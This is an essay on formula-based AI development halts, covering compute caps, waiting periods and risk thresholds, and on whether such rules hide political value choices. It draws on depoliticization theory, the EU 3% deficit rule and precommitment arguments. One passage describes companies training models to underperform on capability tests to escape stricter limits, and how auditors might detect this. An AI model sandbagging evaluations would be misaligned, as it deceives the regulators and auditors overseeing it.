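# Formula-based AI halts and democratic control over value choices

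## What a formula-based AI halt is and which choices it contains

A formula-based AI halt is a rule that stops or slows AI development when a measured quantity passes a set limit, without a new political decision at that moment. The quantity might be the computation used to train a model, a score on a set of tests, or an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. A legislature, a regulator, a group of states, or an AI company binding itself writes the rule in advance and specifies the trigger, which is the condition that starts the halt.

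Interest in such rules grew quickly in 2026. The leading AI companies were using their own models to help build the next ones, and some researchers feared this would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better successor faster than people can understand or control it. More than 1,000 employees of those companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing", or deliberately moderating, the progress of the most advanced AI (the "frontier"). About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists ways for a government to do this. Other proposals followed in the autumn, and most of them contain a number, such as a percentage of computing power, a count of days or a probability. Much of the political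 argument is about who picks that number and whether the public can do anything about it.

### The parts of a formula

A halt formula has five parts. There is a metric, the quantity that somebody will measure, and a limit on that metric. There is a measurement procedure, which covers who measures, how, and with what access to the companies. There is a consequence for crossing the limit. And there is a rule for changing the formula, even if it is only that the legislature must pass a new law. (If the drafters leave this last part out, somebody will probably change the formula anyway, without a procedure.)

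Larsen and Dean (2026), for example, propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies shift computing power, or "compute", away from work that makes AI more capable. They model a 15% cap on compute for such work. Their sample company devotes 64% of its compute to this kind of research and development and 19% to serving customers. To calculate these shares, a company logs every job on its chips, converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, and uses AI classifiers and human reviewers to sort the jobs into "capabilities" and "non-capabilities". It then publishes the shares, and an independent auditor checks them.

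Larsen and Dean count a job as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also serves safety, and they admit that a crisp definition is hard to give. Counting only jobs whose main purpose is capability would give a lower figure from the same logs. The figure also depends on whether idle chips count towards total compute, as they do for the sample company, which has 7% of its compute idle. A similar company that put exactly 15% of its total compute into capabilities work would comply. If the auditor divided by running chips only, the same work would make up 15/93 of the total, about 16.1%, and the company would be in breach.

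The limit, like the metric, is a choice. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very fast AI progress driven by AI itself, by a year. They also think that a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover. The 15% figure therefore reflects a judgment about how much delay is worth having, not a threshold for safety. The consequence is a choice too. Larsen and Dean would send the freed compute to customers and safety research, but a harsher rule could make companies switch the chips off. The proposal's website has a slider that runs from "Faster" to "Slower", and in law somebody would have to hold the power to make that adjustment, for example by changing the cap from 15% to 10% or 30%.

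### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used to train a model, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations. Regulators can impose a reporting duty, closer monitoring or a ban on models that exceed it. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), measuring compute is technically feasible, and only a small number of companies have significant amounts of it. Developers also know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it, so regulators can apply the rule before a dangerous model exists.

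But compute is a proxy for risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how courts and regulators might treat it as one even where no law sets a formal threshold. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach the same capabilities, so a fixed limit catches less and less of what worried the people who set it.

A capability threshold defines the limit by what a model can do. It usually comes with safeguard requirements, so a company may proceed with a model that has some dangerous ability only if the company has certain protections in place. The AI Futures Project suggests measuring capability with a combined score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, ideally including some private tests to make it harder to game. To avoid stricter limits, a company could still train its models to underperform on tests of AI research ability. The AI Futures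 Project thinks auditors could probably detect this, for instance by training a model further on such tasks, which should reveal any hidden ability.

A risk threshold sets the limit in terms of the probability and severity of harm. The AI Futures Project gives the example of requiring a company to incur less than 1% existential risk per month, where existential risk covers human extinction and humanity's permanent loss of power over its own future. This is much closer to what people worry about than a count of operations. But no instrument can measure this risk, so experts have to estimate it, and they may disagree by a lot.

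### Formulas and discretion

An agency that applies a formula checks whether a number is above or below a threshold. The alternative is discretion, where a person or body judges each case individually. An agency with discretion can consider a company's security, its rivals' position and a worrying recent incident, and it can treat two models with identical test scores differently.

Some advocates of formulas would prefer good discretion if they could get it. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) describes the ideal as a competent team that decides at every moment how much AI research, and of what type, is good to do, but drops it because nobody could agree on it or legislate it. Westover is more worried about safety cases, a compromise between discretion and a formula. A safety case is a company's argument that a model will not cause harm or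 escape human control. If auditors find it unconvincing, the company must stop development until it has dealt with their concerns. Nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so Westover expects confused rulings, favoritism and heavy pressure to approve. Westover therefore prefers blunter stopgaps, such as barring models less than six months old from AI research.

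### The proposals of 2026

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) sorts ways of slowing AI into three types and recommends combining them in sequence. Input limits reduce the resources, such as compute, that go into AI development. Safety gates hold up further development until a company meets a safety standard. Speed limits cap how much progress is allowed at a time. The four options that the AI Futures Project published three months earlier fit these types fairly well.

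The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company keeps for internal use. To enforce it, the government could require companies to spend 100% of their compute on external inference, which means running finished models for outside customers, leaving none for training. The AI Futures Project sees the pause as a stopgap and concedes that companies could still stockpile data for later training and make models cheaper to run. An auditor could check a 100% rule without much dispute, but the pause is not fully formula-based because the government, rather than a measured quantity, determines when it starts and ends. The closest thing to a trigger is the project's advice to slow down sharply at roughly the point where companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. The project worries that AI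 may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time people agree that it has reached this one.

A less drastic input limit sets minimum shares, such as at least 70% of a company's compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could tell safety research from capabilities research, so it proposes that auditors check whether the company has published its code and results, which is easier. A company that included capabilities work in what it published would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. An outside firm could also use external inference to generate training data and send it back, so companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

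Leicht grants that input limits are easy to measure and agree to, but thinks they are also fairly easy to game. With fixed percentages, the minimum shares are a true formula, but some decisions still require judgment. Auditors would decide case by case what a company may keep unpublished, and the government would adjust the percentages based on capability measurements, by amounts the proposal does not specify.

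Two proposals would make companies wait before using new models for AI research. The AI Futures Project's best guess at a limit on automated research would let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a "speed limit" one of five principles for legislation on frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". His speed limit is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal at length.

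The count of days is a clear formula, but somebody still has to judge whether a new model is significantly more capable than the last one and whether a given job counts as improving future models. Amodei would also give a qualified agency discretion to lengthen the wait substantially, but he mentions no power to shorten it.

Anthropic has adopted a version of this rule for itself, as an experiment, with a wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) linked the gap between 14 days and Amodei's own recommendation to pressure from investors and competitors. Häggström had likened Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown to braking from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) changed the 50 to 85 in response to the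 14-day wait. Lifland estimates, with wide uncertainty, that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and a wait of 14 days by about two weeks. These critics object that the wait is too short, not that a formula sets it.

Amodei's announcement also left the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model entirely to the company's discretion, rather than tying it to a score or count. Anthropic had delayed this first and largest stage of training by at least six weeks, until January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security.

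Safety gates leave the most to judgment. Under Amodei's fifth principle, a company could not train or deploy a model above a set level of capability unless its safety and security had improved to match, and a regulator would have to decide what counts as a match. The AI Futures Project's fourth option, the cap on risk, uses a numerical comparison, but it relies heavily on expert opinion. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much risk each company will create over a set future period. The regulator would take a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company, and compare it with a limit such as 1% a month. The limit itself rests on guesses about how likely a takeover is and how long the dangerous period lasts.

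The AI Futures Project nevertheless considered this the best of its options if a government could run it well, because a company could earn the right to move faster by being safer. But it worried that a hostile government could use risk scores to punish a company it disliked, and nobody could prove that the assessors' judgment was biased. A compute limit, by contrast, applies to all frontier companies equally.

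The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has proposed something closer to a textbook trigger. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If research crossed a threshold, companies would get incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example into spreading existing AI capabilities more widely. Although the thresholds would be firm, companies could turn down the incentives.

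None of these proposals is binding international law. On December 1, 2026, Lifland still treated an international slowdown deal as something for governments to negotiate. Amodei calls his principles an early outline of possible legislation, and the 14-day wait binds only Anthropic, for as long as Anthropic chooses. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that by October the Trump administration had rejected calls for a slowdown. In the five national polls he collected, between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, though each poll worded the question differently. Leicht expects politicians to act eventually, and to do something crude, such as shutting down a lab or two, if nobody has given them a better design.

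### A hidden choice or an earlier one

Depoliticization means moving a decision, or the appearance of responsibility for it, away from open political choice. Officials can appear less responsible for a decision while keeping their power over it. For example, a minister might answer a complaint by saying that the index passed the limit, even though the minister chose the index. Democratic contestation is the public's practical ability to see, dispute and change a decision. A government can publish a formula in full and still leave citizens with no realistic way to argue with it, if only a few specialists understand the metric or if no procedure exists for amending the limit.

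Critics of formula-based halts say that such rules present political choices as technical findings, so nobody has to take responsibility for whether a halt happens. Defenders reply that agreeing on a rule in advance is itself a democratic choice, and often easier to see than a decision an official makes later at their discretion. Both sides can accept that people choose the number in the formula, but they disagree about whether using a formula hides that choice or only means it is made earlier.

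The waiting period is a good, simple test case. The figures under discussion are 14 days, 60 to 90 days, six months and nine months. Forecasts can inform the choice but cannot settle it, because it also depends on how people weigh the dangers of AI against its benefits and against the prospect of China catching up. A legislature that debated the figures in public and voted for one would make the political choice before the rule took effect. If an agency instead took the figure from a forecasting model and put it in a technical annex, many citizens would first hear of the choice when the rule stopped something or let it through.

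## The case that technical rules hide political choices

Political scientists have studied numbers in technical annexes for about 25 years, mostly in rules on interest rates and government budgets. Hardly any of them were thinking about AI, but a rule that caps a government's deficit works much like one that caps a company's compute, and the case against deficit caps applies to compute caps with fairly few changes.

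### Governing at one remove

Most of this literature starts from a 2001 article by the political scientist Peter Burnham about Britain's Labour government. After its election in 1997, Labour handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England and adopted rules to limit its own borrowing. Burnham defined depoliticization as "placing at one remove the political character of decision-making". *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* (2013), a conference paper that takes its title from Burnham's article, describes how ministers stood to gain credibility with the financial markets while, in Burnham's words, "off-loading responsibility for the consequences of unpopular government decisions".

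In *Depoliticisation*, Burnham (2015) describes state managers who distance themselves from the contested side of governing and thereby "paradoxically enhance political control". For example, a finance minister who writes the borrowing rule, chooses the years it covers and can rewrite it later keeps most of the power over borrowing while deflecting most of the complaints.

Flinders and Buller (2006), in *Depoliticisation*, sorted these maneuvers into three tactics. The institutional tactic is to hand a decision to a body at arm's length from ministers, such as a central bank. The rule-based tactic is to adopt an explicit rule and then say that ministers are bound by it, as with Labour's "golden rule" for public borrowing. The preference-shaping tactic is to persuade people to expect less of government, for instance by telling them that globalization leaves it no choice about economic policy.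 A formula-based halt is rule-based, but in practice it would probably involve all three tactics. An arm's-length body would have to take the measurement, and a government that wanted a loose limit could tell voters that competition with China left it no alternative.

Colin Hay, another political scientist, places issues on four levels. According to Leighton's review of Hay's book, *Why We Hate politics by Colin Hay*, the lowest is the realm of necessity, where people think nobody can do anything about an issue. The next levels up are the private sphere, the public sphere outside government, and government itself. An issue becomes more political as it moves up and less political as it moves down. Ministers move interest rates down one level when they hand them to an independent bank, and they move the environment down two when they leave it to consumers' shopping choices.

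On this map, a legislature that adopted an AI halt would at first be politicizing the pace of AI, which companies now mostly set themselves. Hay would probably welcome the change. In *Why We Hate Politics*, Hay (2007) uses the example of polluting companies to explain what politics is for. None of them can afford to restrain itself unless it is confident that the others will too, so a public authority has to bind them all. Companies racing to build the best AI are in a similar position.

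The critique applies only afterwards, once officials start to describe a triggered halt as something that just happened. Whether a formula depoliticizes therefore depends on the comparison. It looks bad next to an open vote on each halt and fairly good next to a decision in a company's boardroom, and critics should say which comparison they mean. *Rethinking (De)Politicisation in Liberalism* adds that Hay's scheme leaves out ideology and power, so it can show that an issue moved without explaining who moved it or why. Those questions are worth asking about any halt formula. For instance, a company that already spends most of its compute on serving customers would lose less than its rivals from a rule on compute shares.

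Matt Wood and Matthew Flinders argued in 2014 that depoliticization also happens outside government, an argument Wood summarizes in *Rethinking Depoliticisation*. They add a societal form, in which the media, interest groups and politicians stop discussing an issue, and a discursive form, in which people may still discuss it loudly but treat one option as the only one. Wood's example is immigration, which can be prominent and still depoliticized if people discuss only how to limit it.

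The 2026 argument over waiting periods shows a little of this problem. When the choice is between 60 days and nine months, people who think the public should own the most capable models, or that nobody should build them, have no number to propose. Wood also acknowledges that governments can handle an issue at arm's length while the public argues about it fiercely, as with IVF. Adopting a formula would not by itself end public argument about AI.

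### Why a number gives good cover

Officials could also distance themselves from a decision by giving it to a committee, but they often want a number instead. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that numbers appeal most to officials whom nobody trusts, because quantification lets people make decisions without seeming to decide. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and river works, developed strict rules of cost-benefit analysis because railroads, power companies and rival agencies kept attacking its projects. French state engineers, whose position was more secure, could rely more on their own judgment. A new AI regulator with a small staff and some of the world's richest companies as opponents would face the same pressure to rely on numbers.

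Porter's account only partly supports the critics, though. The Corps had to show its calculations because outsiders refused to take its word, and that refusal was healthy.

In a 1998 article on commensuration, which means expressing different qualities in one common unit, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens point out that the unit makes comparison possible and that whatever does not fit it tends to drop out of the discussion. Under a 15% cap on capabilities work, for example, an hour of computing that makes a model better at medicine would count the same as an hour that makes it better at AI research. Whoever wrote the cap would have treated the two as equal, either deliberately or by default.

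It is also unclear how much science can contribute to the number. In 1972 the physicist Alvin Weinberg coined the word "trans-science" for questions that look scientific but that science cannot answer. One of his examples was whether a very small dose of radiation raises the mutation rate in mice by half a percent, which would take about eight billion mice to establish directly. Another was the chance of a very unlikely reactor accident, since nobody can build a thousand reactors and watch them for ten thousand years. The monthly chance that an AI company causes a global catastrophe is also trans-scientific, and an experiment to measure it could itself cause the catastrophe. Experts can still give useful estimates, but they have to decide whether they would rather err high or low, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. An official who needs a limit has to go beyond what the experts know.

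In 1995, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner described how US agencies covered that gap when they set limits for toxic chemicals. The science fell well short of determining a specific number, so the agencies made policy judgments and presented the whole result as science. Wagner called this the "science charade" and attributed it to incentives. Judges defer to agencies on scientific matters, and a limit that looks scientific spares an agency a political fight. Wagner thought some officials did not notice they were doing this, which makes the critique harder to dismiss because it can be true of a rule whose drafters were all honest.

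### Five steps and the 3% rule

Together these works suggest how a political choice disappears from view:

1. A dispute about ends (what to protect, and at what cost) turns into a dispute about measurement.
2. A small group picks a number.
3. People come to treat the number as a finding.
4. When the rule has unwelcome effects, officials point to the rule.
5. Anybody who objects has to do so in technical terms.

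The European Union's limit on budget deficits is a favorite example. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set two "reference values" for governments, a yearly deficit of 3% of gross domestic product (GDP) and a public debt of 60% of GDP. *Why 60 and 3 Percent?* (Priewe, 2020) recounts that in 1981 a senior official in the French finance ministry asked two junior colleagues for a figure that would help hold down cabinet ministers' spending requests. One of them, Guy Abeille, later told Le Parisien that they had dreamt up 3% in less than an hour, "without any theoretical reflection" (translated in CounterPunch, *How Europe’s Budget Straightjacket was Born*, 2014). French negotiators took the figure to Maastricht, and the Germans accepted it.

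This story depends on what the inventors told journalists some thirty years afterwards. The Independent's *Fetish figure that threatens the single currency* gives another version, in which the drafters took 60% from the debt that European countries happened to have at the time and worked out the 3% to match. The arithmetic does fit. Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, use a simple equation:

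Δb = d − g × b

Here b is public debt as a share of GDP, Δb is its change over a year, d is the deficit as a share of GDP, and g is the growth of GDP including inflation. When the negotiators met, 5% was a reasonable guess for g. With debt at 60% of GDP, growth would reduce the ratio by 0.05 × 60 = 3 points a year, so a deficit of 3% would leave it unchanged. Both accounts could be partly right, since the French may have proposed the 3% figure and this calculation may have given it credibility. Priewe reports that Hans Tietmeyer, a German negotiator, remembered a "rough connection" between the two values and admitted that the reasoning was not precise science.

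Growth later fell to around 3%. At that rate, a deficit of 0.03 × 60 = 1.8% holds debt at 60%, while a deficit of 3% holds it at 100%. Governments kept the 3% limit anyway. They had already made it stricter in the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which turned it into a hard ceiling, although the treaty's drafters had meant the reference values to help spot "gross errors" in budget policy.

Hardly anybody seems to have claimed that the 3% figure was scientific. Buti and Gaspar, senior officials at the European Commission and the International Monetary Fund, write that neither value has a solid basis in theory or evidence and that nobody ever claimed one. A Commission spokesperson, quoted by Bruxelles2 in *The 3% bar*, called the figure "not really scientific". People came to treat it as a finding anyway. Plehwe and Neujeffski, in *Mickey Mouse Numbers in Economic History*, write of the "near-mythical"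 role of such thresholds, and Priewe complains of a taboo on questioning them when governments discuss reform. The 3% rule is therefore a better example of people getting used to a number than of Wagner's charade.

The last two steps followed. French governments of left and right used the rule for three decades to justify spending cuts and tax increases, according to CounterPunch. Later reforms added country-specific targets and limits on the "structural" deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions and so depends on an estimate of where the economy would normally be. Somebody who only wanted to keep a local hospital open might have to dispute that estimate. Buti and Gaspar are more favorable, arguing that numbers give public debate a clear focal point and people a basis for holding policymakers to account. They have a point about the 3% figure, which any voter can remember,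 but this is much less true of the structural deficit.

### The same steps in an AI halt

People who argue about the pace of AI disagree mostly about ends, such as how much danger is worth accepting for earlier medical advances and who should have a say. A formula replaces these questions with technical ones, such as what share of compute goes to capabilities, and the choice of unit can hide how much risk the rule allows. The AI Futures Project's example of a risk limit, less than 1% existential risk per company per month, sounds small. But a company that stayed at the limit for a year would run a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99^12). For three such companies with independent risks, the total would be about 30%. A legislature would surely debate a bill that allowed a 30% chance of catastrophe every year for longer than one with "1%" in an annex, though the two bills could have identical effects.

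Very few people have picked the numbers so far. Two authors modeled the 15% cap on capabilities work, a small research group suggested the nine-month wait, and the 60 to 90 days came from the chief executive of a company the rule would bind. All of them were open about it. The trouble would start if somebody copied one of these figures into a bill without its caveats.

An AI limit could also go out of date much faster than the 3% deficit limit did. Slower growth undermined the arithmetic behind that limit over decades, whereas more efficient algorithms can change within a few years what a compute threshold covers. This might help the critics' opponents a little, since people who check the number would notice a badly outdated one sooner than a slightly outdated one.

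The critique is stronger for an AI halt than for a deficit limit because blame is harder to assign. Finance ministers mainly have to explain themselves when they cross the 3% limit. An AI halt would make the news, but the worse outcome may be that the trigger never goes off. Suppose that a model trained with slightly less compute than the limit helps somebody cause a disaster. The company and the minister would both say, correctly, that the company had complied. Nobody would have decided at the time to let the model through, so nobody would have a decision to defend.

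Objectors would also find compute shares harder to challenge than budgets. Anybody can look up a government's deficit, but only a company and its auditors would see the logs behind its compute shares. An outsider who suspected that a company was over the 15% cap would need to know that the answer may depend on whether idle chips count, and even then could not check it. Somebody who objected to AI for a reason the metric leaves out, such as job losses, would have no calculation to dispute.

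Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) apply this critique to AI in *The Last Vote*, accusing current AI governance of a "depoliticized framing" that treats a question of democratic authority as a problem of optimization. They mostly assert this, and do not show that a particular rule misled anybody. They then propose an Incident Severity Score, with committees that could order a company to shut down an application that exceeds a set risk threshold. Unlike most proposals, theirs would include affected communities and civil society groups on the committees. But the score is still a number with a limit, and somebody has to choose its weights. Alternatives are probably hard to design, since even critics this hostile to technocracy proposed a formula.

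### Concealment and accountability

Critics tend to treat two charges as one. The first is concealment, where people do not realize that anybody made a choice. The second is loss of accountability, where people cannot get anyone to answer for the choice or change it, even if they know somebody made it.

The 3% limit is mostly a case of lost accountability. Its origin is publicly known, and officials admit that it has little scientific basis. But it sits in a protocol to the EU treaties, which Priewe describes as almost impossible to change, so voters who object to the number have nobody to vote out. A political choice can also be concealed while accountability remains largely intact on paper. An agency head might choose a capability threshold for political reasons and present it as the result of testing. The government could still dismiss the agency head and change the threshold within a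 week, but voters are unlikely to punish a choice they have not noticed.

Concealment and lack of accountability need different remedies. If Congress debated a 60-day wait for months and then wrote it into a treaty with China, it would conceal nothing but would still leave the next Congress little room to change it. Defenders call this precommitment and count it as a strength. Publishing the reasons for a number helps against concealment, but it does little for accountability unless somebody can act on the objections.

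Claims about lost accountability and claims about concealment also need different evidence. To show a loss of accountability, one can look up who has the power to amend a rule and what happened to officials after it went wrong. Showing concealment requires evidence of what people believe, but the works on depoliticization mostly infer it from how officials behave and do not test whether voters were fooled. Hay (2007), in *Why Westminster must put its house in order*, makes a bolder claim, that governments which hand off decisions cut the link between voters and policy and so help to drive citizens away from politics. That may be right, but turnout and trust can fall for many reasons, and a decline over the same decades does not show how much of it depoliticization caused.

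### Replies to the critique

Critics of depoliticisation accept the obvious reply that moving a decision does not take the politics out of it. Flinders and Buller call the process "arena shifting", as Wamsley notes in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* (2025), and Burnham argued that ministers keep control. The reply does defeat a cruder version of the critique, which holds that any rule or agency is bad for democracy just because it stands between voters and a decision. *Governing at arm's length* rejects that view. Democratic Audit's *The expansion of arms-length government*, a shorter statement of the same argument, treats undemocratic results as one thing for designers to consider and denies that delegation must produce them. This seems right, so a critic of AI halts has to look at the particular formula, who does the measuring, and who can amend the formula.

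Defenders can also say that a legislature is free to repeal a rule. British politicians often break or adjust their fiscal rules, as Wamsley observes, and Germany and France broke the 3% limit in the early 2000s, after which the EU loosened its pact slightly. Such cases weaken the charge about accountability, because the governments were not really bound, but they strengthen the charge of concealment, because a minister who could change a rule misleads the public by saying that it leaves no choice. Germany and France are also two of Europe's most powerful governments, so their success in winning some flexibility does little to reassure a citizen who wants the rule changed. Under an AI halt, the best-connected company might get an exemption more easily than the public could get an amendment.

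A harder problem for the critics is that their concept may fit everything. It counts as depoliticization when ministers delegate a decision, and also when they go on controlling it from behind the scenes. Silence about an issue counts as the societal form, and a loud but narrow debate as the discursive form. Burnham complains that the more expansive uses end in the "rather bland assertion that 'depoliticisation is everywhere'". Hay similarly accuses Burnham of treating depoliticization as something that a capitalist state simply needs. *New Labour and the politics of depoliticisation* cites other scholars who point out that ministers often want to look strong and in charge, above all in a crisis. A president might well want to take personal credit for halting a dangerous AI project. That ought to count as evidence against the critique, but some versions of the critique leave no room for such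 evidence.

The critique can be tested on a particular rule. Suppose Congress adopted a 90-day wait. If the critics are right, officials would answer complaints by citing the 90-day figure but would seldom defend it. Hearings would focus more on whether a model was "significantly more capable" than on whether 90 days was the right wait, and the figure would remain in force after the forecast that justified it no longer held. The critics would be wrong about that rule if candidates at the next election campaigned for 30 days or for 180, and voters could tell them apart.

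### A rule that hides nothing

In a transparent law on waiting periods, Congress would state plainly what it was trading away. It might explain that it chose 90 days over nine months because it preferred a higher risk of losing control of AI to a higher risk of falling behind China. It would name the people who proposed the figure and the companies that stood to gain from it. A named official would have to defend every halt on its merits and, at regular intervals, every period without one. Ordinary people could object to the tradeoff without disputing a measurement.

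Probably no formula could fully meet this standard, because a rule about compute involves hundreds of small choices and almost nobody would read a list of them. A government could still disclose the few that change the outcome. But even full disclosure would only address the complaint that the choices are hidden. Accountability would also require somebody with the power to change the number in the formula to respond to objections, and it might require the number to lapse unless Congress renewed it.

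Many critics would still prefer to have no formula. Hay quotes Lord Falconer, a cabinet minister who in 2003 praised the transfer of power from politicians to "those best fitted in different ways to deploy it", and calls the remark an extraordinary admission. Hay wants elected politicians to take hard decisions themselves and be seen taking them. For AI, that would mean the government deciding on each halt and defending its decision in public. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would go further and give affected groups formal authority over high-risk uses, including a veto.

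The success of Hay's remedy depends on the politicians who apply it. The Trump administration made a political choice openly and in its own name, as Hay asks, when it rejected calls for an AI slowdown. But most people seem to have wanted a different choice, going by the polls that Hendrix collected.

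## The case that a rule agreed in advance is itself a democratic choice

Under Hay's remedy, politicians would decide on each halt when the time comes. Defenders of formulas think this is the worst time to decide. A company would have a finished model and a great deal of money at stake, its rivals would be close behind, and the president might face an election in five months. A legislature that settled the rule two years earlier could weigh the same dangers with much less at stake in any one model. These defenders therefore see the vote on the rule as the democratic choice, which the halt only carries out.

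The defense combines four arguments that can succeed or fail separately. People may bind themselves against pressure they can foresee. A published number is easier to challenge than a judgment nobody wrote down. Officials with discretion make value choices too. And a rule is fairer if people agree on it before they know whom it will burden.

### Binding oneself in advance

The theory of precommitment owes most to the political theorist Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) takes its title from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore any later order to release him. Elster defined binding oneself as carrying out one decision now to make it more likely that one will carry out another later. The earlier decision must also change something in the outside world, which a private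 resolution does not, and it must be easier than the later one would have been. Smokers can bind themselves by no longer buying cigarettes, but leaving a pack at home by accident doesn't count because it isn't a decision.

Elster's *Ulysses Revisited*, a chapter of his later book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), gives passion, changing preferences and time-inconsistency as the main reasons for binding oneself in advance. Time-inconsistency is probably the most relevant to AI. Suppose a government gives full weight to whatever happens this year and half weight to anything later. In 2026 it considers whether companies should be free to release a risky model in 2028, which would bring benefits worth 60 that year and expected harm worth 100 afterwards. Both are in the future, so the government halves both, compares 30 with 50, and decides against the release. In 2028 the benefits are immediate and count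 in full, so it compares 60 with 50 and allows the release, even though it has learned nothing new about the model. A government that expected this of itself would have a reason in 2026 to give up the power to change its decision later.

The philosopher Philip Pettit reaches a similar conclusion from the legal maxim that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Politicians have a stake in where electoral boundaries run, so many countries have a commission draw them. *Depoliticizing Democracy* (Pettit 2004) describes parliament as keeping "hands-off" control over the commission, which has to justify its decisions by guidelines that all sides have accepted. Pettit would like a similar body for criminal sentencing, where a single horrific crime can push every politician towards harsher punishment even if the existing system works well. AI could create similar pressure, either to shut down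 a harmless product after one shocking incident or to drop every limit after one Chinese breakthrough.

The same worry applies inside companies. People who have spent a year on a model will probably look harder for flaws in a test it failed than in one it passed. If they set the acceptable level of risk before training, they at least have to admit to themselves that they are changing it. Otherwise, they can measure the risk first and then sincerely conclude that it is acceptable. This is a good argument for setting the limit early, but motivated reasoning may then affect the measurement instead, so that an estimate of 1.2% is revised to 0.9% and falls under a 1% limit.

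A bolder claim is that constraints make democracy possible. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks how a self-governing people can accept limits it inherited. According to the summary in Kis (2009), *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, Holmes answers that a collection of individuals cannot decide anything together until they have settled on a procedure, and that they would make no progress if the procedure were always open to change. Holmes compares constitutions to the rules of grammar, which help people speak.

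A halt formula is not much like grammar, because it rules out a particular decision, letting the company carry on, rather than telling a legislature how to decide. Defenders need a narrower version of Holmes's argument, in which a halt protects future choices that AI might otherwise remove. If people lost control of an AI system, no later majority could vote to get it back, whereas a majority that regretted a 90-day halt would have lost only 90 days. Even this argument depends on what rivals do during the halt, since someone who expects China to gain a permanent lead in those 90 days will see the halt as the irreversible step.

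### Rules and discretion

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer explained in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) that a rule applies a generalization even in cases where it is false. A restaurant that bans dogs because they annoy customers will turn away a quiet dog and admit a screaming child. If the manager made an exception whenever the ban failed to serve its purpose, the restaurant would no longer have a rule. Similarly, a 90-day wait would delay harmless models and let companies use dangerous ones on day 91.

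Defenders accept these errors because discretion produces errors too. Suppose that ten of the next hundred frontier models are dangerous. A crude rule stops eight of them, along with twenty harmless models. A panel of experts free from pressure would do better, stopping the same number of dangerous models but only four harmless ones. But suppose commercial and political pressure leads the panel to approve half of the models it would otherwise have stopped. It then stops four dangerous models and two harmless ones. Compared with the rule, it lets four more dangerous models through and spares eighteen harmless ones. The rule is better than this panel if one dangerous model does more harm than four and a half needless halts. People can disagree about that ratio and about how much pressure would sway the panel, so choosing a rule over discretion involves a judgment about values.

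Every use of discretion also involves a value choice. An official who approves a model after reading a safety case has decided how much risk is worth taking, as has anyone who sets a risk limit, but the official may never have put a figure on it. Five approvals in a row, each with an independent 2% chance of disaster, carry a combined chance of nearly 10%, and perhaps nobody chose that level of risk. Critics who object that a formula conceals a political choice should object to this as well.

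Schauer also pointed out that a rule takes power from the people who apply it and gives it to the people who write it. When a legislature writes a halt formula, power shifts from the regulator to elected politicians, which is roughly the opposite of what critics of depoliticization fear. But a regulator that writes its own formula keeps its power and can also use the formula to deflect responsibility for its decisions.

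A rule agreed in advance also gives outsiders something specific to challenge. An opponent of a 90-day wait can ask why it isn't 60, a newspaper can print the figure, and a candidate can promise a different one. Pettit thinks that in a democracy the people should have two roles, as voters who choose lawmakers and as editors who can challenge the laws those lawmakers produce. Elections help to find policies that the public has good reason to want, and challenges help to remove policies that serve only a faction. Editors also influence lawmakers without changing a word, because lawmakers anticipate their objections. Similarly, a regulator that expects a fight over its number will probably choose it more carefully.

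The comparison supports some formulas more than others, because Pettit requires that people who challenge a decision have some prospect of success. Publishing "90 days" helps challengers a great deal, but publishing a compute share that outsiders cannot check helps them much less. The argument also works only against discretion that leaves no record. If a regulator had to publish its reasons for each approval, critics would have more to examine than a number, and they could test whether it treated similar companies alike. Defenders of formulas can fairly answer that officials learn to write reasons that reveal little, while a number is hard to make vague.

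### Agreeing before anybody knows whom the rule will hit

Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that a government should act by rules "fixed and announced beforehand", so that officials cannot tailor their decisions to particular people. Such rules have a serious advantage over discretion for AI. A president who disliked one company's chief executive would find it harder to halt that company under a published limit than under a power to act against unacceptable risk.

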